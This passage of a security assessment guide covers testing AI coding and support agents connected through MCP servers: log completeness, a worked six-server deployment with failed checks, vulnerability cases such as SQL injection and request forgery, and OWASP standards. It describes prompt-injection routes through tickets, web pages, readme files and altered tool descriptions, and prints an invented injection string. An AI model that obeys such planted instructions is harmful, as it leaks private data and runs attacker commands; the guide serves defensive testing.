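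OWASP recommends masking sensitive fields before storage, but it also counts overly broad suppression of logs as a weakness. A company could keep recipients, file paths and record numbers in full, since investigators need them most, and mask long texts and anything that matches a known secret format.

To test whether the central log is complete, the assessor makes 300 calls spread across all servers, including some that fail, and checks that each one was logged. If the log loses 1% of calls at random, 300 calls have a 95% chance of exposing the loss, while 50 calls have only a 39% chance.

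For the tampering test, the assessor deletes one entry from a practice copy of the log and alters another. Both changes must trigger an alert. OWASP suggests protecting log files with SHA-256 or with HMAC, which combines a hash with a secret key. A plain SHA-256 hash stored beside the file gives little protection, because anyone who edits the file can compute a new hash. Keeping the hash on another machine avoids this.

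The reconstruction is a drill in which one person plants an incident, such as a ticket that leads the agent to copy a practice record to a test address. A colleague who doesn't know the details then has half a day to work out from the logs which user and servers were involved and what data left the company. The drill should include at least one action that the agent's own log can't show, such as a server adding a blind-copy recipient to an email, as `postmark-mcp` did.

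### A coding agent with six servers

Suppose a company wants to release a coding agent to 25 developers. The agent has six servers and 71 tools.

| Server | Where it runs | Tools | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code host | Remote | 24 | Private and public repositories |
| Issue tracker | Remote | 14 | Plans and internal bug reports |
| Monitoring | Remote | 7 | Error reports from the live product |
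| Library documentation | Remote | 3 | Public reference pages |
| Database | Local | 8 | Customer records |
| Browser | Local | 15 | Any website |

The deployment passes ten checks, which cover the server list, approval records, definitions, a planted marker, prompt content, approving everything, a changed launch entry, frozen code, sign-in secrets and revocation. Reading all 71 definitions takes about five hours at four minutes each. No leak appears in 30 runs of the planted-marker test, but a rare leak is still possible.

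It fails seven checks, and the assessor can't complete the other three.

| Check | Result | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Origin | Fail | The browser server's maintainers archived it two months after the company approved it, and a known flaw lets hostile instructions start programs | Blocks release |
| 7. Saved approvals | Fail | Approvals never expire, but the company's limit is 90 days | Fix within 30 days |
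| 8. Starting a local server | Not completed | Passed in the terminal; automated builds have no practice environment | Blocks use in builds |
| 10. Changed definition | Fail | After a restart, the model receives a changed description that nobody has approved | Blocks release |
| 13. Secrets kept apart | Fail | The browser server can read the database password | Blocks release |
| 14. Token audience | Not run | Two vendors have not given permission for the test | Does not block |
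| 16. Permissions | Fail | The issue tracker token can delete projects, which no task requires | Fix within 14 days |
| 18. Combined access | Fail | Direct calls copy a marker from a private repository into a public comment | Blocks release |
| 19. Complete call log | Fail | The central log lacks 100 of the 300 test calls, all of them to the two local servers | Fix within 30 days |
| 20. Protected, usable log | Not run | The logging team has no practice copy | Run within 30 days |

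The frozen-code check passes partly because nobody has updated the browser server. Its version and dependencies still match the approved ones, which include the flaw the maintainers will never fix. An assessor who ran only that check would have recorded the server as safe.

### Which failures block release

The company needs to set a release rule before it has the results, because a team with a launch date will be tempted to call its own failures minor. Under one workable rule, a check is critical if failing it could let an outsider run code or read or change private data, with no other tested control to prevent it. In this deployment, nine checks are critical: 3, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15 and 18. A critical failure blocks release. If the assessor can't complete a critical check, the company may release only the tested part, so here the developers can use the agent in the terminal but not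 in automated builds.

The archived browser server blocks release because a developer could trigger the flaw just by asking the agent to read a hostile web page. The unapproved definition change also blocks release because the operator of any of the four remote servers could give all 25 developers' agents new instructions overnight. A gateway that compares digests and withholds changed tools would fix this for the remote servers. The local servers' descriptions should change only with their code, which the company has frozen.

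Any hostile code in the browser server could read the database password and use it to access customer records. Moving each local server into its own container would probably be enough to pass the test, but CoSAI warns against treating a container as a strong security boundary and suggests adding sandboxing such as gVisor or Kata Containers.

The combined-access failure is the hardest to repair. A network filter stopped the fake password in check 9 because the test address wasn't on its list. The filter can't stop a public comment, because the agent needs the code host for its ordinary work. The company could have the gateway refuse writes to public repositories once the agent has read a private one. This follows CIS's emphasis that the server or gateway must decide what a call may do, and that a request from the model is not an authorization. Developers would then have to start a new session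 whenever they wanted to answer a public issue.

The other failures can wait, but each needs an owner and a deadline. The issue tracker can restore deleted projects for 30 days. The laptops keep their own record of local calls for a week, which investigators could collect if the local servers can't erase it. The token test can wait because each vendor runs a separate authorization server, so one vendor's server shouldn't accept another's tokens. This would no longer apply if the company moved two of the servers to a shared sign-in.

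Releasing the agent without the browser server may be quicker than repairing that server. The agent would then have five servers and 56 tools. This removes the archived package and the program that could read the database password, though another local server added later could read it too. If the company replaces the browser server instead, the assessor has to check the new server's origin, definitions and code, because the earlier passes applied to different software.

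### How a total score hides a failure

The deployment scores 50% if unfinished checks count as zero, and 59% if the company leaves them out. Leaving them out rewards a team for skipping a check it expects to fail.

A high score is more misleading. Suppose the company fixes every failure except the changed-definition one, and the three unfinished checks pass. It then scores 19 out of 20, or 95%, but an outside operator can still put new instructions into every developer's agent.

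Weighting the checks doesn't solve this. If the nine critical checks count for five points each and the other eleven for one, the maximum score is 56. Failing one critical check leaves 51 points, or 91%, and a company that requires 90% would still release the agent. Whatever the fixed weights, passes on minor checks can make up for one serious failure if the list is long enough.

The first results are clearer as counts: four critical failures, one critical check unfinished, three other failures and two other checks not run. The company can still use a percentage to track its own progress across assessments, as long as the list of checks stays the same.

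### When to repeat the assessment

Scheduled checks catch changes that nobody reports. LatticeFlow AI sets weekly automated scans for shadow servers, and reviews permissions periodically and after every change. With weekly scans, a server added on a random day goes unnoticed for three and a half days on average, compared with about six weeks for quarterly scans. Comparing definition digests takes little enough compute to run whenever a client fetches a tool list. Running the full checklist once a year is a reasonable minimum, though none of the published cases establishes the best interval.

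Some events should lead to a partial repeat without waiting for the schedule:

| Event | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| New server | All checks that apply to it, and combined access |
| Approved change to a definition | Definitions, planted marker |
| New version of the host | Prompt content, saved approvals, starting a local server, changed definition, changed launch entry |
| New or additional model | Planted marker, combined access |
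| New token or wider permission | Secrets kept apart, token audience, permissions, revocation, combined access |
| New protocol version | Changed definition, sign-in secrets, complete call log |
| Security advisory for an installed component | Origin, and any check the flaw affects |

A new server requires another combined-access test, even if it passes every check on its own. Adding a seventh server to the coding agent creates six new pairs, and one of them may combine access to private data with a way to send it out.

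The NSA recommends following vendors' notices and public issue trackers as well as CVE records. A team that watched only CVE records would have missed the fixes for the Python SDK and OpenCode flaws when the developers released them, because neither flaw had a CVE number at the time.

Host updates may arrive too often for manual testing, but the company can automate most of the host checks with its two practice servers and run them on one machine before the other developers receive the update. Holding back an update delays its security fixes, so the tests should take hours, not weeks. If the new version fixes a serious flaw but fails a check, the company can install it and disconnect the affected servers until the check passes.

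## Comparison with application security practice: Akamai's server review

Most of the 20 checks guard against a dishonest server operator or a careless host. Honest developers can also make ordinary programming mistakes, which security teams have long known how to find. Akamai, a cloud and security company, searched for such mistakes in about 300 official MCP servers and presented the results at two security conferences in 2026.

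The researchers examined how each server authenticated its clients, what its tools could do, and how it passed commands to the system behind it. They built an automated, AI-supported tool to analyse the large number of servers. Akamai's post describes flaws in three projects that connect agents to databases.

| Server | Flaw | Who could exploit it | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache Doris MCP, up to 0.6 | One argument reached the database unchecked | Anyone controlling a connected client | Patch after 33 days |
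| Apache Pinot MCP, up to 1.1.0 | No login over HTTP, and a weak check on queries | Anyone able to reach the server | Optional login after 14 days |
| Alibaba RDS MCP, all versions | No login for a tool that returns table structures | Anyone able to reach the server | No fix |

The Doris flaw is an SQL injection, in which an attacker supplies text that the database runs as part of a command. The Doris server verified each user's token and inspected queries before running them. But its `exec_query` function also accepted a database name and put it in front of the query without checking it. An attacker could enter something like `sales; DROP TABLE orders; --` (an invented example) to delete a table. The query check missed such text because it covered only the first part of the query.

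The attacker may not need to take over the client. The model writes the arguments, so a hostile instruction in a support ticket might lead it to write the harmful database name. Techzine's *Multiple vulnerabilities found in Anthropic's Git MCP server* describes a similar attack. The security company Cyata found three flaws in Anthropic's reference Git server, including a faulty file-path restriction and a failure to check text before passing it to the Git command line. An attacker who combined them could read or delete files, or run shell commands if the agent also had the Filesystem server. The agent only had to read a malicious readme file for the attack to start. Anthropic released patches in December 2025, about six months after Cyata's report.

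The Pinot server listened for connections on every network interface and required no login. It accepted any query that began with `SELECT`, the SQL command for reading data. The details Akamai gives show only that an attacker could read any table, although it warns of a full remote takeover of the database. The flaw still received the maximum severity score of 10.0. StarTree, which develops the server, had already added OAuth as an option in October 2025, so an assessor has to check that the administrator switched it on.

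The Alibaba tool searches an index that may contain table names and structures. These are usually less sensitive than the data itself, though they can help an attacker plan further attacks. Alibaba classified the report as "not applicable" for a fix, so a company that uses this server has to restrict network access to it.

Akamai calls the three servers representative of a broader problem. Three published cases can't establish that, because the researchers could have published the same three whether they had found only those or a hundred flawed servers. Divya (2026), in *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools*, reports 253 verified vulnerabilities in 118 MCP servers, so Akamai's three are unlikely to be isolated cases. But the number of affected servers doesn't show what share of all servers have such flaws.

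The token audience check would probably have caught the Pinot and Alibaba servers, because they would have answered a request with the wrong token instead of returning status 401. None of the 20 checks would have found the Doris flaw, so a company that runs its own servers also needs an ordinary security test of their code.

### The same request forgery in five organisations

A server that fetches web pages for a model may fetch any address the model supplies if it doesn't check the address first. An attacker who influences the model may then be able to make the server request a page from the company's internal network, which the attacker couldn't reach directly, in an attack called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

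Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that five organisations had fixed SSRF flaws in their MCP servers by October: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin says he reported all five.

The Google case, a flaw in MCP Toolbox for Databases from version 0.3.0 to 1.4.0, has the best public record. OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) rates its severity at 8.0 out of 10. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, the toolbox did some cleaning of user-controlled values, but its HTTP client didn't safely limit redirects. A check on the input alone would have missed the flaw.

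JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched content. One checked the domain against an approved list, and the other fetched any address. A test of one tool is therefore poor evidence about the other tools on the same server. These details come from Mohiuddin, who says JPMorgan confirmed the flaw and rated it medium.

In May, Mohiuddin predicted that teams that share no code would keep making this mistake. The five fixes fit his prediction, though a fair test would also count the servers he examined and found no problem with.

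Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, describes two ways attackers get around a simple address check. The document is an Internet-Draft by the same researcher and has no standing as a standard. An attacker can supply a permitted address that redirects to a forbidden one. An attacker can also use DNS rebinding, in which a hostname points to a public address when the server checks it and to an internal address when the server connects. The server therefore has to check the actual address when it connects, and again after every redirect.

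The draft's scanner, mcp-safeguard, sends a harmless request, a redirect to a restricted address, and a direct request for cloud credentials. Syed had tried it only on purpose-built test servers. He also recommends that servers refuse tool calls before the opening handshake, but this is already out of date because the July 2026 revision of the protocol removed the handshake.

An assessor can run a similar test on a practice copy of the server. The forbidden target should be a harmless internal web page, because a cloud provider's real metadata address may return working credentials.

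| Address given to the tool | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| A permitted test page | The server fetches it, which shows that the test works |
| The internal page | The internal page's log contains no request |
| A permitted page that redirects to the internal page | The log still contains no request |
| A hostname that switches to the internal address after the first lookup | The log still contains no request |

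The assessor should send these requests directly to the server, because a model might refuse or correct a strange address and so hide the flaw. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a training page from a maker of web testing tools, explains that an MCP server is a web API and accepts requests from any client able to send them. The page also describes servers that hide a tool from some users without stopping them from calling it. To test for this, the assessor calls an administrator's tool by name from an ordinary account.

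### How established practice is built

Application security practitioners divide this work among several documents and methods. OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) contains the requirements. AppSec Adventures' *OWASP ASVS 5.0 Released* (2025) describes version 5.0 as a major update with restructured requirements and expanded guidance for cloud services and APIs.

ASVS has three levels. Level 1 is the minimum for any application, and each higher level adds requirements for systems that need more assurance. Somebody must adapt a requirement to a particular application before it can be used as a test. Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, give an example from version 4.0.1, which requires an application to check new passwords against a list of breached ones. In their test for a medical records system, an administrator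 tries to create an account with the password `Passw0rd`, and the system should refuse.

The OWASP Web Security Testing Guide explains how to test for SQL injection (WSTG-INPV-05), the kind of mistake in the Doris server, and for request forgery (WSTG-INPV-19). A tester who applied these two entries to every tool argument would have had a good chance of finding both flaws.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components and their versions, so that a company can compare them with published vulnerabilities. This comparison can't reveal unpublished flaws. Published records may also be incomplete. *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes* (Barnes, 2026) reports two security advisories for packages of the web framework Laravel, neither of which had a CVE number when the fixes came out. One concerned another request forgery flaw. A company usually has no component list for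 a remote server unless the vendor supplies one.

In a penetration test, people attack a system with its owner's permission. They may follow written test cases, explore freely, or do both. Exploration matters because the requirements can't cover every combination of features, such as the Git server and the Filesystem server on the same machine.

### OWASP's AI verification standard

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* applies the ASVS approach to AI systems. The latest stable release, version 1.0, has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, and version 1.01 is in development. Chapter 9 covers agents and chapter 10 covers MCP.

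The standard has three levels:

- Level 1 contains basic controls for every AI system, including internal tools.
- Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions. OWASP advises most production systems to meet at least this level.
- Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other likely targets of sophisticated attacks.

The support assistant with its customer records would belong at Level 2.

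Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, a summary from the consultancy LRQA, lists the standard's requirements for MCP. A company should get components from trusted sources and connect only to approved servers. Servers should validate the access token on every request and check whether the user may call the requested tool. The standard also covers secure transport, schema validation and screening tool responses for hidden instructions before the model receives them.

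An assessor has to check whether such a control works, not only whether the company has one. Cisco's description scanner flagged clean and tampered sessions at almost the same rate, so a company could install a similar product for tool responses and gain very little. The planted-marker test gives better evidence of whether the control works.

A pre-release draft of the MCP chapter also required clients to keep a hash or saved copy of each tool definition, and to seek re-approval before anyone could invoke a changed tool. The checklist is stricter because it also keeps the changed text from the model until re-approval. The draft's requirement numbers changed during editing, so an assessor should work from the released text and cite its version every time, as in `v1.0-C9.4.3`.

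In September 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced an Agent Control Standard for agentic systems. SANS, a security training organisation, describes a joint effort called MOSAIC that links the terms and controls of different AI security standards. Such a mapping could help a company avoid repeating the same test for different standards, but it can't show that two similarly worded requirements require equally thorough tests.

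### Mapping the agent checks

The following table groups the 20 checks by their nearest established counterpart.

| Agent checks | Nearest practice | Fit | What the assessor has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin, frozen code | Component inventory and SBOM | Direct | Include packages that hosts download at launch |
| Secrets, token audience, sign-in, permissions, revocation | ASVS requirements and web tests for access control | Direct | Repeat the tests across all connected servers |
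| Complete and protected logs | Logging requirements | Mostly direct | Add the digest of the tool list |
| Server list, approval records | Asset inventory | Needs adapting | Search users' configuration files and vendors' clouds |
| Prompt content, saved approvals | Tests of consent screens | Needs adapting | Vary the arguments, because one approval may cover many calls |
| Starting a local server, changed launch entry | Command injection tests and change control | Needs adapting | Treat the configuration as something an attacker may write |
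| Approving everything, combined access | Penetration tests that chain several steps | Needs adapting | Put the attack in text that the model reads |
| Definitions, planted marker, changed definition | None close | New | Examine how text affects the model's choices |

Nine of the 20 checks are direct matches. A penetration tester with no experience of agents could run most of these after a day's preparation, which also makes them easier to outsource. The adapted checks need someone who understands how the host stores approvals and what it passes to the model.

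The last row is different because a tool description is both documentation and an instruction. Cequence, which sells API security products, contrasts this with a normal API, whose documentation helps developers but doesn't usually determine what a program does when it runs. A false sentence added to a tool description can change an agent's next action, while adding it to an API manual wouldn't change how existing programs run.

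SQL injection also involves text that a program wrongly treats as a command, but developers can reliably prevent it with parameterised queries. These send the command and the user's values separately, so the database never interprets a customer's name as SQL. Language models have no equally dependable way to separate instructions from data. The host can label a description as untrusted, but the model still processes the label and the description together and might follow a hostile instruction in the description.

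Deleting all descriptions would remove that route, but the model would have to guess what each tool does from its name and parameters. A company could instead write its own short descriptions for the tools it uses and have a gateway substitute them for the server's text. This works well for a few stable tools, but 71 descriptions would need regular maintenance. Tool results can also still contain instructions.

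### Re-approval and browser extensions

Browser extensions are a familiar example of third-party code that updates after a user has approved it. An extension declares the permissions it needs, such as access to the pages on a particular site. When an update requires a permission that triggers a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts. Updates that stay within the existing permissions install without a prompt.

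This is a sensible compromise because the browser enforces the permissions. An extension with access to one site can't read another just because its developer rewrote its description, so the user needs to reconsider only when the permissions change.

An MCP tool definition sets no such limit, and an unconfined local server can use all of the user's rights whatever its definition contains. The extension rule would also miss changes that matter:

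| Change to the ticket server | Would a rule based on permissions ask again? | Is a new review useful? |
|---|---|---|
| It requests permission to delete tickets | Yes | Yes |
| A description now tells the model to forward customer addresses | No | Yes |
| A new tool exports every ticket using the existing read permission | No | Yes |
| The vendor corrects a spelling mistake | No | Hardly |
| The server secretly copies each comment elsewhere | No | A prompt wouldn't show it |

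The comparison also fails for distribution, because an extension update is a numbered package that researchers can download and compare with the previous one. A remote MCP server can send one definition to a security researcher and another to a customer without releasing a new version.

Extensions do share one weakness with MCP servers. A new owner can misuse the permissions that users granted to the previous one without triggering a new permission prompt. For example, an extension with permission to read every page could start copying what it reads. The blind copies in `postmark-mcp` similarly abused access that the email tool already had.

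Part of the browser's method still applies. OAuth scopes are limits that the connected service enforces, so a request for a wider scope should require new consent. A gateway can enforce a list of permitted tools in the same way. The company still needs to compare the text of descriptions directly.

### Why one clean run proves less

If a tester sends the harmful database name to the Doris server twice, the server should build the same query both times. Passing the test once after the repair is therefore good evidence that the server handles that input safely, although an attack with a different input might still work. When the result depends on whether a model follows a hostile instruction, the same test can pass in one run and fail in the next.

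Suppose an assessor runs the planted-marker test 20 times and the marker never leaks. Let *p* be the true probability of a leak in one run. If the runs are independent, the probability of 20 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^20. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which such a lucky streak has a 5% chance:

```text
(1 − p)^20 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139
```

The result rules out leak rates above about 14% at that confidence level. The actual rate could be zero or one run in ten. For large numbers of clean runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs closely approximates the upper limit.

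| Clean runs, with no failure | Highest failure rate still allowed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A leak rate that looks small in a test can matter in daily use. If the true rate is 1%, there is an 82% chance that 20 test runs will show no leak. But if 25 developers each run four sessions a day under the same conditions, the chance of at least one leak each day is 63%.

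A single leak in 20 runs also changes the conclusion, because the measured rate becomes 5% and the upper limit rises to about 22%. The assessor shouldn't discard that run as a fluke and start again, since almost any system would eventually pass if the test were repeated until it came back clean. The number of runs and the pass condition have to be in writing before the first run.

The runs also have to represent the range of possible attacks. Most attacks in Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment ended the same way both times, so repeating one attack 20 times mainly measures that attack. Running 20 different attacks once each covers more of the range but gives less information about each attack. Running ten attacks ten times each seems a reasonable compromise, though the 3% limit doesn't strictly apply to such a mixture.

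Much of the checklist does not need repeated runs. A gateway set to block unapproved tools should refuse every call to them, whatever the model writes, and the assessor can test that refusal directly. Moving a control out of the model therefore makes it easier to test, and makes it harder to persuade the model to bypass it. The assessor can then use repeated runs for tests that depend on the model's choices, such as the planted marker and combined access.

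### Do checklists find vulnerabilities?

Elder and colleagues compared four ways of finding vulnerabilities in OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with almost four million lines of code. Five researchers and 63 graduate students took part. For the scripted method, they wrote 131 test cases based on ASVS. For the exploratory method, students spent three hours each looking for flaws however they liked. The other two methods used automated tools, one to attack the running application and the other to scan its source code.

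| Method | Vulnerabilities | More severe | Found by no other method | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted tests based on ASVS | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Exploratory tests by people | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Automated attacks on the running application | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Source code scanners | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |

Exploration found about five times as many severe vulnerabilities as the scripted tests. But 62 students contributed to that total, so the counts partly reflect how many people were looking. The hourly rates are a fairer comparison, and exploration's rate is still much higher. These rates come from 12 student teams per method, after the researchers removed one extreme value from each.

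The scripted tests found the widest range of flaws, with at least one in nine of the ten categories of OWASP's general Top Ten. The exception was outdated components, which none of the four methods was designed to find. Eleven of the flaws would have gone undetected without the scripted tests.

An earlier study by Austin and colleagues compared the same four methods on three other medical records systems and ranked them differently. Scripted tests found 136 vulnerabilities and exploration only 13. The contents of the test suite probably explain much of the scripted total. Of the 137 scripted cases, 58 concerned logging and auditing, and 99 of the 136 vulnerabilities were logging failures. Elder and colleagues had 5 such cases among 131 and found 3 logging failures. The applications differed too, but the results fit the expectation that scripted tests mostly find the kinds of flaw they were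 written to check.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues tested checklists directly in *Less is More* (2022), though on a different task. They asked 150 people to review a code change containing two vulnerabilities: an error message that revealed sensitive information and a weak encryption algorithm. Of the participants, 71% reported at least three years of professional software development experience.

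The researchers divided the participants into four groups:

- One group received no special instructions.
- Another was asked to focus on security.
- A third received the same request and a checklist based on OWASP's code review guide.
- The fourth received the request and a shorter checklist tailored to the code and its two flaws.

Asking participants to pay attention to security made them about eight times as likely to detect the vulnerabilities. Neither checklist significantly improved detection beyond that, even though the tailored one covered exactly the flaws in the code. Participants are unlikely to have ignored the checklists, because the software warned them when they left items unanswered.

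Checklists may still have an effect, because an experiment of this size can miss a modest benefit, and this one included only two flaws in one short review. Both checklist groups had also received the security instruction, so the researchers didn't measure what a checklist does for people who haven't been asked to think about security. In a company where nobody usually asks, a checklist might help by reminding reviewers to think about security.

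Braz and colleagues cite other studies with mixed results. In one experiment with students, a checklist led to more findings and half as many false alarms, but three other experiments found no significant difference from reading without one. They also cite a study of vulnerability reports on HackerOne, a platform where outside researchers report flaws to companies. Researchers there were 2.92 times as likely to find a new vulnerability when developers hadn't followed OWASP's checklist. That is a correlation, and teams that complete checklists may be more careful in other ways.

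The agent checks resemble Elder and colleagues' scripted tests more than a code review checklist. A checklist item such as "are secrets protected?" relies on the reviewer to notice the problem, whereas the test with fake secrets produces a log that either contains another server's marker or doesn't. The disappointing result for code review checklists may therefore apply less to these checks. They probably share the scripted tests' weakness, though, since nobody would have included a test for instructions hidden in an addition tool before researchers thought of that attack.

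A company with five days for an assessment could spend three on the checklist and have someone who knows the product explore freely for the other two. That person should begin with the servers that combine private data with a way to send it out, and each new finding can be added to the checklist.

Neither study included AI agents. Researchers could test the checklist directly by building a practice deployment with ten hidden faults, such as a changed description or a token that two servers accept, and giving teams the same number of hours to find them. Some teams would get the checklist, and others would get only an instruction to look for security problems. At least half of the faults should come from people who haven't read the checklist, so that teams with the checklist can't find every fault by looking it up.
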